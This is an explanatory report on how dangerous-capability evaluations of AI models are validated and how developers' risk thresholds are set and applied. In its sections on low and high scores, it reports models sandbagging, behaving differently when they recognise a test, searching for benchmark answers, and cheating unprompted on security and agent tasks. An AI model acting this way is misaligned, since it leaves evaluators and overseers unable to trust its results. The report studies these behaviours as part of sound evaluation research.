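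Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) may therefore be good evidence that a model can troubleshoot experiments but poor evidence that it could guide a novice through an attack. Messick also described how interpretations go wrong: a test may leave out important parts of what it is meant to measure, or its scores may partly reflect something irrelevant. For example, difficult prose in a science exam lowers poor readers' marks below what their knowledge deserves, and clues in the wording of the questions raise some people's marks above it.

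*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI by starting from the claim someone wants to make. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it can probably also solve algebra problems from a textbook. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model reasons as well as a human expert, because reasoning includes common sense and much else that the problems don't test. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. A flawed test can still be useful if evaluators make a narrower claim.

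Benchmark designers often don't supply this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks for language models. They found that:

- 78.2 per cent defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions are contested.
- 53.4 per cent gave evidence of construct validity.
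- 32.4 per cent compared models with a human baseline.
- 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it probably missed many dangerous-capability tests. Some of those are better than average, such as the VCT, which has an expert baseline and uses problems from real laboratories. But the review suggests readers shouldn't assume a benchmark measures what its name implies.

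### From a score to a harm

To get from a test score to a danger, evaluators have to make three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

| Inference | What could make it wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From score to skill | Weak elicitation, leaked answers, shortcuts | Fresh questions, agreement between different kinds of test, records of how the model reached its answers |
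| From skill to real task | Users who can't act on advice, physical work, active defenders | Trials with people, realistic agent tasks, observation of real use |
| From real task to harm | Few people who try, other obstacles, strong defences | Data on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do |

Using many tests makes it more reliable to infer a model's skill from its scores, but only if the tests have different weaknesses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that averaging many measurements should improve an estimate even if each benchmark has problems. But averaging can't remove an error that all the tests share. If ten written tests all describe the problem clearly, their average doesn't measure how the model handles a confused description.

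A randomized trial gives the most direct evidence about whether a skill helps with a real task. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a difference AI caused in one trial may not appear with other people, tasks or models. Agent tests have the same limitation. *ABC-Bench* recommends choosing tasks that match the steps of a route to harm, so that together the results indicate whether a model could complete the whole route. This is better than an arbitrary collection of tasks, but evaluators would still need to test whether the model can get from one step to the next when it has to work with its own mistakes and partial results.

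In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to rate 19 studies of properties that could make a model hard to control, such as deception and self-replication. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured the right property, covered all of it, and would generalize to real use. No study scored well on generalizing to real use. The two studies of self-replication had opposite results, so Uuk and colleagues called the evidence on it "speculative". They stress that such ratings describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025.

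For the inference from task to harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and 2 per cent succeed, which gives 20 successful attacks. If a model raises the success rate to 3 per cent, there will be 30. If it also makes attacks so easy that the number of attempts doubles, there will be 60. A capability test provides evidence mainly about the success rate, so it could miss most of the increase from 20 to 60.

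The other numbers are very uncertain even in computer crime, where there is a lot of data. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. They base the success rate on results from the cyber range The Last Ones, which they call the best public stand-in for success in real crime but not a direct measure of it. For biology, they conclude there is too little evidence to calculate a figure.

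If the three inferences are independent, someone who is 80 per cent confident in each should be only about 51 per cent confident in the whole argument. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that some safety benchmarks assume that their tasks are good proxies for real harms.

### Why a score can be too low

Weak elicitation is probably the easiest cause to measure, because testers can give a model more resources and see what changes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let models use far more tokens than usual, summarize their earlier work when they ran out of context, and submit more than one answer.

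On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the token limit from 64,000 to 5 million added an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, although the researchers used only 12 problems. Gains on both tests varied widely between models. On a programming benchmark that already allowed up to 16 million tokens, almost doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every score.

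The results on computer security are the most worrying for dangerous-capability evaluations. All ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, which is 20 times the limit used for the institute's published time horizons. Newer models also made better use of high token limits, so a test with a fixed low limit may understate progress more with each generation.

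Some of these gains would be hard for an ordinary user to get. In half of the main runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and on Humanity's Last Exam this greatly increased the benefit of trying again. An attacker can often tell whether a break-in has worked, but a novice biologist usually can't tell which of several answers is right. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test set-up unless it explains how the testers elicited the performance.

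Refusals can lower scores even more if testers count them as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions on SecureBio's human-pathogen test, so under that scoring it could not have reached 10 per cent, however much it knew. Agents can also refuse partway through a task or fail because a tool is broken. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* found both problems in its records and urges other evaluators to check theirs.

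A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports that adding random noise to models that were hiding their ability significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The experiment suggests that evaluators can sometimes detect sandbagging, but it doesn't show how often models sandbag without being trained to. Developers may also have a motive to lower scores. SecureBio warns that, because a high score can bring burdensome restrictions, a company could suppress its model's score on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying capability keeps growing.

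Evaluation awareness makes sandbagging harder to rule out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly recognize some tasks as tests and behave differently than they would in real use. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily lower a model's score, and the model might try harder. But if a model that knows it is being tested does badly, the score alone can't show whether it was unable or unwilling to do better. A developer who wants to use a low score to rule out a dangerous capability therefore also needs evidence that the model was trying.

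### Why a score can be too high

If a model has seen the answers, its score partly measures memory. Answers can leak into the training data, or an agent can find them during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, reported in late 2025 that the company Scale AI had caught models searching the internet for benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent.

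Cheating is sometimes much rarer. NIST searched its own records and found that models had solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and at least 0.1 per cent on a programming benchmark. The search could have missed some cases.

Shortcuts let a model answer correctly without having the skill being tested. Chan and colleagues note that simple statistics, such as the length of a genetic sequence or the proportions of its chemical letters, are enough to solve some benchmarks for biological models. The same benchmark could therefore measure real understanding in one model and trivial pattern-matching in another. Evaluators can check for this by removing the shortcuts and repeating the test, as SecureBio did with the VCT.

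Agents can also raise their scores through reward hacks and other kinds of cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK institute found cheating in 7.8 per cent (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1 per cent (GPT-5.4) of runs on its security tests. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute saw no clear link between capability and cheating, but NIST cites an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, so the relationship may depend on the tasks.

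Even a modest amount of cheating can make a result almost meaningless if it happens on the most important tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. R&D World reports how much the model's time horizon depended on the way METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
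|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting the runs with cheating as failures probably gives too low an estimate, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives too high an estimate, because the model might not have been able to. Leaving them out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the ones METR needed most.

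### What a pass or a fail is worth

In 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti argued that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but that passing doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous. If a model passes a test of biological facts, critics can reply that an attacker needs laboratory methods, not facts. If it then passes a test of laboratory methods, they can reply that a novice wouldn't know what to ask. Evaluators respond to each objection by building a slightly harder test. Righetti worried that models would eventually match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures, such as pausing development.

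A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this happens and where the argument needs qualifying. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. The table shows how they should change that estimate after different tests.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
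| Easy | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Hard | 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| Easy, but 30% of dangerous models hide their ability | 66.5% | 60% | 22% | 17% |

The easy test fits Righetti's description, because failing it is very reassuring and passing it changes little. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence of danger, but failing it is less reassuring, because some dangerous models also fail it. Evaluators therefore need both kinds of test. Righetti's first claim depends heavily on models performing as well as they can. If 30 per cent of dangerous models hide their ability, as in the last row, the easy test provides almost no evidence either way.

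Righetti proposes deciding in advance which tests would be convincing enough to justify action, and working backwards from an ideal one. In the ideal test, many non-experts would each get $50,000, about three months and a space like a garage laboratory. They would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding a method and buying the equipment. Half of them would have AI, and the rest only the internet.

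Active Site's 153-person trial came fairly close to this, but the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks. Even an ideal trial could be hard to interpret. If most people succeeded both with and without AI, that would be alarming, but restricting AI models would do little to help.

#### Cost and delay

*BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, argues that such trials are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. Giving 150 people $50,000 each would cost $7.5 million, almost four times the budget of the Active Site trial. That expense is a good reason not to run such a trial for every model, but a weaker reason never to run one, since delaying a leading model or restricting it unnecessarily could easily cost a developer more.

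Delay is a bigger problem, because developers may replace the models before a trial of them finishes. This makes a slow trial more useful for confirming a danger than for clearing new models. A comment on SecureBio's article points out that if one model clearly helps people, a more capable successor presumably will too, and evaluators can turn to whether the safeguards work. A negative result, however, is outdated as soon as a better model appears.

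Developers have also acted on weaker evidence than Righetti expected them to demand. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra, because neither company had been reassured that its model was safe. Tightening protections in this way is the most practical answer to Righetti's worry, because it doesn't require a conclusive test. But both companies released their models, and a long pause might be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

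#### Tests that are themselves dangerous

A realistic enough test can create the danger it is meant to measure. A successful biological trial would leave some participants with new skills, and the break-in at Hugging Face began as a security test. Righetti suggests using a virus that is defective or causes only mild, treatable illness, having an expert supervise, and leaving the most dangerous steps to a trusted team that works with law enforcement. These precautions are sensible, but each makes the test less like a real attempt.

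Uuk and colleagues conclude that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a study that generalizes well to the real world. If so, conclusive evidence is lacking partly because researchers are behaving well, and regulators who demand the same standard of proof for every risk will tend to neglect the worst ones. Developers and governments could still use Righetti's idea of agreeing in advance, but they would have to agree on which combination of safe, imperfect results is enough.

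### Realism against secrecy

The closer a test is to a real attack, the less of it evaluators can safely publish. A question about a general laboratory method reveals little, but a detailed question about making a particular pathogen more dangerous could help an attacker even without the answer. SecureBio therefore thinks the most relevant tests may have to stay completely private.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a model that Meta planned to release openly. It divides its biology tests into public ones, private ones on skills with both good and bad uses, and private ones on work that corresponds directly to harmful agents or stand-ins for them. The report concludes that releasing the model is unlikely to increase catastrophic risk, but acknowledges that its tests cover only knowledge and experimental design. Outsiders who want to check that conclusion can fully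 inspect only the public tests, which are the furthest from the danger, and have to trust Meta about the most relevant evidence.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private even in ordinary benchmarks, because secrecy also helps keep answers out of training data. Evaluators can make a private test easier to judge by publishing their methods, a few harmless sample questions and the marking rules. *ABC-Bench* recommends having a program check an agent's output wherever possible, so that marking depends less on the opinions of graders whom outsiders can't question.

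Independent auditors can inspect material that evaluators can't publish, but their value to the public depends on whether they can freely report what they find. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version with fewer restrictions. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's account before publication.

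## How thresholds for action are set

Looking back on its own policy, Anthropic (2026) describes its capability thresholds as "if-then" commitments, because reaching one is supposed to trigger stricter safeguards. The wording of a threshold matters because very few specify a test or a score, so someone has to decide whether mixed results amount to, for example, "significant" help.

### The parts of a threshold

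A threshold for misuse usually names an actor, a degree of help and a harm. It may also give a comparison point, and it should lead to specific measures. The table breaks down the two chemical and biological thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy into these parts.

| Part | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
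| Degree of help | The model helps "significantly" | The model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison point | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic's own measures | Filters, vetted access, jailbreak testing, protection against theft | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers |
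| Anthropic's advice to the whole industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |

Changing any one part can change whether a model meets a threshold. A model that greatly helps novices make a poison that could kill ten people doesn't meet the first threshold, because the harm is too small. A model that helps a trained team make a known weapon faster arguably meets neither threshold, since the first concerns people with basic training and the second concerns new weapons.

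The degree of help is the hardest part to define. Anthropic treated a fivefold gain as the warning sign in its trial of Claude Opus 4, but the first threshold gives no ratio, so two careful people could disagree about whether a doubling counts. The second threshold is easier to picture, because evaluators can ask whether a team would still need to recruit the specialist, but it is much harder to test, because nobody can ethically run that trial.

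The last two rows show a difference between what Anthropic promises and what it thinks safety would take. For novel weapons, the company recommends that the industry aim for security roughly at level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, enough to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's own plan requires only protections at least as strong as its current ones. Under version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, Anthropic designed those protections to stop attackers who don't work for a state. It then expected its higher weapons threshold to require a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). A model that crosses that threshold today therefore triggers weaker requirements than Anthropic expected in 2025.

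The 2025 version of the higher threshold covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", whether by designing new weapons or by speeding up existing work. The current version covers help to any realistic well-resourced team, but only if the team is making something new. Both 2025 thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the current ones leave out.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. An outside review is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has also cut important information from the public report.

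### How other developers word theirs

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is close to Anthropic's first threshold, except that OpenAI states its baseline.

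A model can reach the Critical threshold in biology in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can use connected tools to carry out the whole process of making a known or new biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons are written around people who use a model, so Anthropic would have to address a model acting alone elsewhere in its policy.

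The two levels also differ in when OpenAI has to act. At the High level, it needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would be good enough.

Google defines its critical level by expected harm: a model reaches it by helping actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. Both levels lead to safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before an external release. The critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and comes with a recommended level of security.

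*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the lower level because it makes Google deal with risks before they become severe. But the commentary points out that the two levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google never explains the boundary between them. Google would need to define that boundary to know which of its procedures applies.

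Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges it to be still far from dangerous, the company may raise the threshold. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it means that several models in a row can set off an alert and Google may do nothing except raise the threshold each time.

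In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta first listed catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could produce them, and then asked what the model would contribute to each scenario. A model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario is critical, and Meta stops developing it if it can't reduce the risk. A model that gives significant help without making the scenario possible is high-risk, and Meta doesn't release it until safeguards have brought the risk down. OpenAI says this framework partly inspired its criteria for which dangers to track.

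A made-up example makes the differences clearer. Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a known weapon, and a model doubles that chance to 1 in 500.

- OpenAI would have to decide whether such a small absolute change is "meaningful" help.
- Google would need to know how many people try. With ten attempts the model adds 0.01 expected successes, and with 10,000 attempts it adds ten.
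- Meta could say that the model doesn't uniquely enable anything, because a few people would have succeeded anyway, but it might still count a doubling as significant help and hold the model back.

None of these readings is obviously wrong, so the same test results could lead to three different decisions.

It therefore matters who interprets the thresholds. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, a leadership team decides. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI commentary objects that this doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

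Another objection concerns how sure a company has to be that its safeguards will work. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that without a set level of assurance, the framework "isn’t much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since the framework does oblige OpenAI to write down its reasoning and publish information about its safeguards. But OpenAI could claim to be following it whether it required 70 or 99 per cent confidence that the safeguards would hold.

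### From fixed tests to judgement

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, left much less room for interpretation. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It also planned to set its tests in advance.

Anthropic's tests had a safety margin, measured in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). They were meant to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute that a dangerous model would have. Anthropic would repeat them each time effective compute grew fourfold. Since a sixfold margin is wider than a fourfold gap, at least one round of tests should have fallen inside the margin before a dangerous model arrived.

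This design worked only if evaluators could tell how much more compute would make a harmless model dangerous. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough" to determine how large a margin should be. The policy's changelog records a series of such changes.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold replaces preset tests | Preset tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
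| October 2024 | The sixfold margin goes, as does a rule to spend 1 per cent of compute on elicitation | Specific methods go out of date |
| October 2024 | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, not three | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
| October 2024 | Self-replication becomes a prompt for more testing | The levels first chosen didn't call for stronger protections |
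| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | For weapons, a jailbreak is a likelier route to mass access than theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry | One company can't control the total risk |
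| May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | To match the threat model better |

The case for dropping preset tests looks strong in hindsight. Leading models have saturated most of the question sets that existed in 2023, so a policy tied to them would have been triggered long ago and would be no help in assessing later models. The change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's reason makes sense for novices, who would need wide access to an unguarded model. But the change took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under the changed standard, which makes it look as if Anthropic had fitted the standard to what it could do in time.

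#### The change of February 2026

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it said this had mostly not happened.

Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its test results. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them isn't convincing evidence that the risk is high, and slower studies finish after newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Anthropic could respond to this doubt by protecting its own models, but it couldn't use it to persuade anyone else.

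The other two reasons had little to do with measurement. Anthropic thought that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to implement the protections for the highest levels. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

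Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. If it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, which is the situation people worry about most. The company has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but this puts no pressure on it to pause.

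Critics reply that a commitment is only worth having if the developer keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the company's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic anticipated this reaction in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

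That answers the charge that Anthropic was deceptive better than the charge that its policy is weak. If Anthropic had warned that it might do this, readers who studied the policy had no reason to feel misled. But the old commitment still put pressure on the company, because breaking or rewriting it in public would hurt Anthropic, and most of that harm has now happened. The new policy instead applies pressure by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and set public goals for its protections. Anthropic grades itself on whether it meets these goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

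Anthropic's argument about a race explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, but not why it should avoid stating what evidence would make it want everyone to stop. A company could drop its preset tests and still announce before each round of testing which results would change its mind.

### Acting before the answer is clear

Developers rarely know for certain that a model has passed a threshold, so they need a rule for cases of doubt. A simple calculation shows what such a rule has to weigh. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss if it is dangerous and has no special protections, *e* the share of that loss the measures would prevent, and *C* what the measures cost. The measures are worthwhile if

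p × L × e > C, which is the same as p > C / (L × e).

Weak evidence of danger can justify one measure and not another. To use invented numbers, suppose the loss from a dangerous model would be 100 times the cost of adding filters, and the filters would prevent 80 per cent of it. A developer should then add them if the chance of danger is above 1.25 per cent. Suppose also that a long pause would prevent all of the loss but cost 20 times as much as the filters. If the only alternative were to do nothing, pausing would be worthwhile only above 20 per cent. Once the filters are in place, the threshold for pausing as well would be even higher, because there is less loss left to prevent. A developer who puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent can therefore sensibly add filters and carry on.

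The threshold also depends on who calculates it. A company pays the full cost of a pause but would suffer only part of the loss from an epidemic. If it counted only a tenth of that loss, its probability threshold for pausing would rise from 20 per cent to 200 per cent, so it would never pause.

#### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even allowing for ordinary improvements after testing. If the company couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having reached the threshold, and then check that the model didn't also need the next level of protection.

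Anthropic applied the rule to Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it explained that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for helping people with basic training. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, partly because of the results of its written-plan trial. Anthropic did rule out the higher threshold, and it kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary protections.

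The new protections for Opus 4 were narrow, with filters that mainly targeted long, detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so few ordinary users would have noticed them. Anthropic later said it had implemented the protections at reasonable cost. Opus 4 is a good example of precaution working, but a fairly easy one, because the protections were inexpensive and Anthropic still released the model.

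#### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use software on a user's behalf. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. It trained the model to refuse more requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and used classifiers and a second, reasoning model to monitor conversations for dangerous biology.

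OpenAI reached almost the same outcome as Anthropic, but by discretion. Its framework has no general rule that a model counts as High unless someone shows otherwise. The Safety Advisory Group checks whether automated tests have crossed scores chosen in advance, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the results stay below those scores, the group may conclude that the model isn't High and do nothing more. The framework is cautious in one respect, because it treats any test result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do. But different leaders could have made the opposite decision from the same ChatGPT Agent results without breaking any rule.

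#### Astra and the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level at which the company's framework calls for a halt to further development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. The company put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring far more of its internal work, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

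The halt was only partial, since smaller training and testing continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, six days before it released the model. The security break-in at Hugging Face had prompted some of the pauses, so Astra's test results were not the only cause.

In April 2025 OpenAI had also said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might have reached that level, it was still promising a revision. The company therefore had to decide what counted as good enough while the model's release was pending, which is when the pressure to find an answer is greatest. It still decided in September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*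 (2026).

OpenAI has since argued for settling more of this earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September, calls for structured safety documentation before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those for aircraft or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

#### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

In the cases above, the developer treated doubt as a reason to act. Anthropic did not do so with Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. The decision mattered less in practice because Anthropic already applied its protections for known weapons, and its plan for the higher threshold mainly extends those protections to more uses.

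The current policy also treats doubt differently from the policy that governed Opus 4. The old policy told Anthropic to assume it had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. The current one drops that rule and requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the threshold. This makes little difference for known weapons, because the protections are already in place, but it could matter a great deal for novel weapons, where the evidence consists largely of specialists' opinions. Those opinions leave plenty of room for doubt, which would have counted against the model under the old rule. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

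### Putting numbers on thresholds

Using numbers can reduce the room for interpretation. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

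Almost no company had said in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or which capabilities would make it pause development. The grades apply to documents, not behaviour, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or act more carefully than it had promised. The grades also came before Anthropic and Google rewrote their frameworks in 2026, but numbers are still mostly missing. The clearest exceptions are the thresholds for automated research, which Anthropic sets at a doubling in the rate of progress and OpenAI, for its Critical level, at a fivefold speed-up.

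*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, offers a way to derive a threshold from a tolerable amount of harm. A government could choose how much extra harm per year it would accept, then use the paper's formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to work out how large an increase in attackers' success rate would cause that much harm.

Suppose a government would accept $5 billion a year in extra cybercrime losses from a new model. If the number of attempted attacks and the damage from each successful one stay the same, losses rise in proportion to the success rate. The table uses Anterola and colleagues' estimate of current global cybercrime losses.

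| Current yearly losses | Largest acceptable rise in the success rate |
|---|---|
| $100 billion (low end of the estimate) | 5% |
| $500 billion (central estimate) | 1% |
| $1 trillion (high end) | 0.5% |

The acceptable rise in the success rate of cyberattacks varies tenfold, only because nobody knows how much cybercrime costs. A 1 per cent rise would take the success rate from, say, 2 per cent to 2.02 per cent, a change no existing test could detect. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't lead more people to attempt attacks.

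Such a formula is still useful because it shows which numbers people disagree about. Google's critical level already depends on "additional expected harm", so anyone applying it has to estimate the same quantities, even if only by instinct. Writing the estimates down would let outsiders challenge them, though the result is no more precise than the guesses that went into it.

Another option is to set a numerical threshold for the test result and describe the harm in words, as Gupta and colleagues did in their criteria for trials of attack planning. This makes it easy to tell whether a model has passed, but someone still has to justify the number, and a company that sets its own can choose one that suits it.

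### Thresholds in law

Governments have started to write thresholds too, but the first laws leave most of the judgement to companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of these:

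- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A simple version of marginal risk excludes harm from information the model provides if that information was already publicly available in a substantially similar form.

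The legal definition covers far smaller disasters than the companies' own thresholds. COVID-19, Anthropic's yardstick for novel weapons, has killed more than seven million people by official counts, over 100,000 times the legal figure of 50. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the statutory definition in a separate document.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess their thresholds, and then to follow it. It doesn't forbid them to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for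 a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

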